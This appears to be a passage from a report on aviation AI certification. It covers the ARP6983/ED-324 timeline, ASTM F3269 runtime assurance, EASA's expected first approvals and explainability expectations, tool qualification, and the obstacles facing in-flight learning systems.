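The joint standard ARP6983/ED-324 is also late. A committee of industry, authorities and universities began work on it in 2019. EUROCAE, the European standards body involved, opened the draft to comments in August 2025, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). A presentation that month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, while the committee's own page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed 31 December 2026. Neither organisation seems to have announced that the standard is finished.

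ASTM F3269 is the only published standard in the table that deals specifically with runtime assurance. It describes how to keep an aircraft within safe limits when one of its functions is too complex for ordinary assurance. An authority still has to accept it as evidence for the aircraft in question, so following the standard is not enough for approval.

The first European approvals are likely to be for systems that warn a crew. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected runway-overrun alerts to come first and traffic detection next. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager thought a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, then continuously assessed for safety in service. It is unclear whether EASA has since certified either.

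### Does anyone require a proof or an explanation for each decision?

As EASA describes its approach, it asks for evidence in proportion to the risk, including robustness tests, control over software versions and a description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. It describes no general requirement to prove or explain every decision in flight. After deployment, the responsible organisation has to be able to detect declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour. This is continuous verification of the whole system, and periodic measurements could satisfy much of it.

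EASA wants explanations to suit "the safety and operational context". A pilot who receives a traffic warning may need to see at once where the other aircraft is. If nobody is watching a drone, nobody can use an explanation during its flight. Engineers who investigate a fault need more detail but can wait until after the flight. The second issue of EASA's concept paper has a chapter on explanations for development and for use after operations.

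EASA's position on software tools could help formal verification. An AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it does need qualification if a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check. The same reasoning favours proof certificates, because engineers might have to qualify only the small program that checks them.

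AI that keeps learning in service has much less support. The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. Baheri and colleagues argued in 2022 that systems that change their own behaviour during operation conflict with the FAA's certification guidelines in many ways, because those guidelines assume extensive testing of a fixed design. Even retraining on the ground raises new certification questions, according to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, published in Military & Aerospace Electronics in July 2026. It described both the FAA and EASA as still developing their guidance.

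No authority seems to have approved a civil aircraft whose network keeps learning in flight. A manufacturer using continuous training of the kind Scaleout offers would probably have to freeze each version, test it and have the change accepted before the fleet could fly it. It would also have to gather new evidence that the detector can recognise a vehicle. The proofs for a geofence monitor and its fallback would still hold, because they do not depend on the network's weights.
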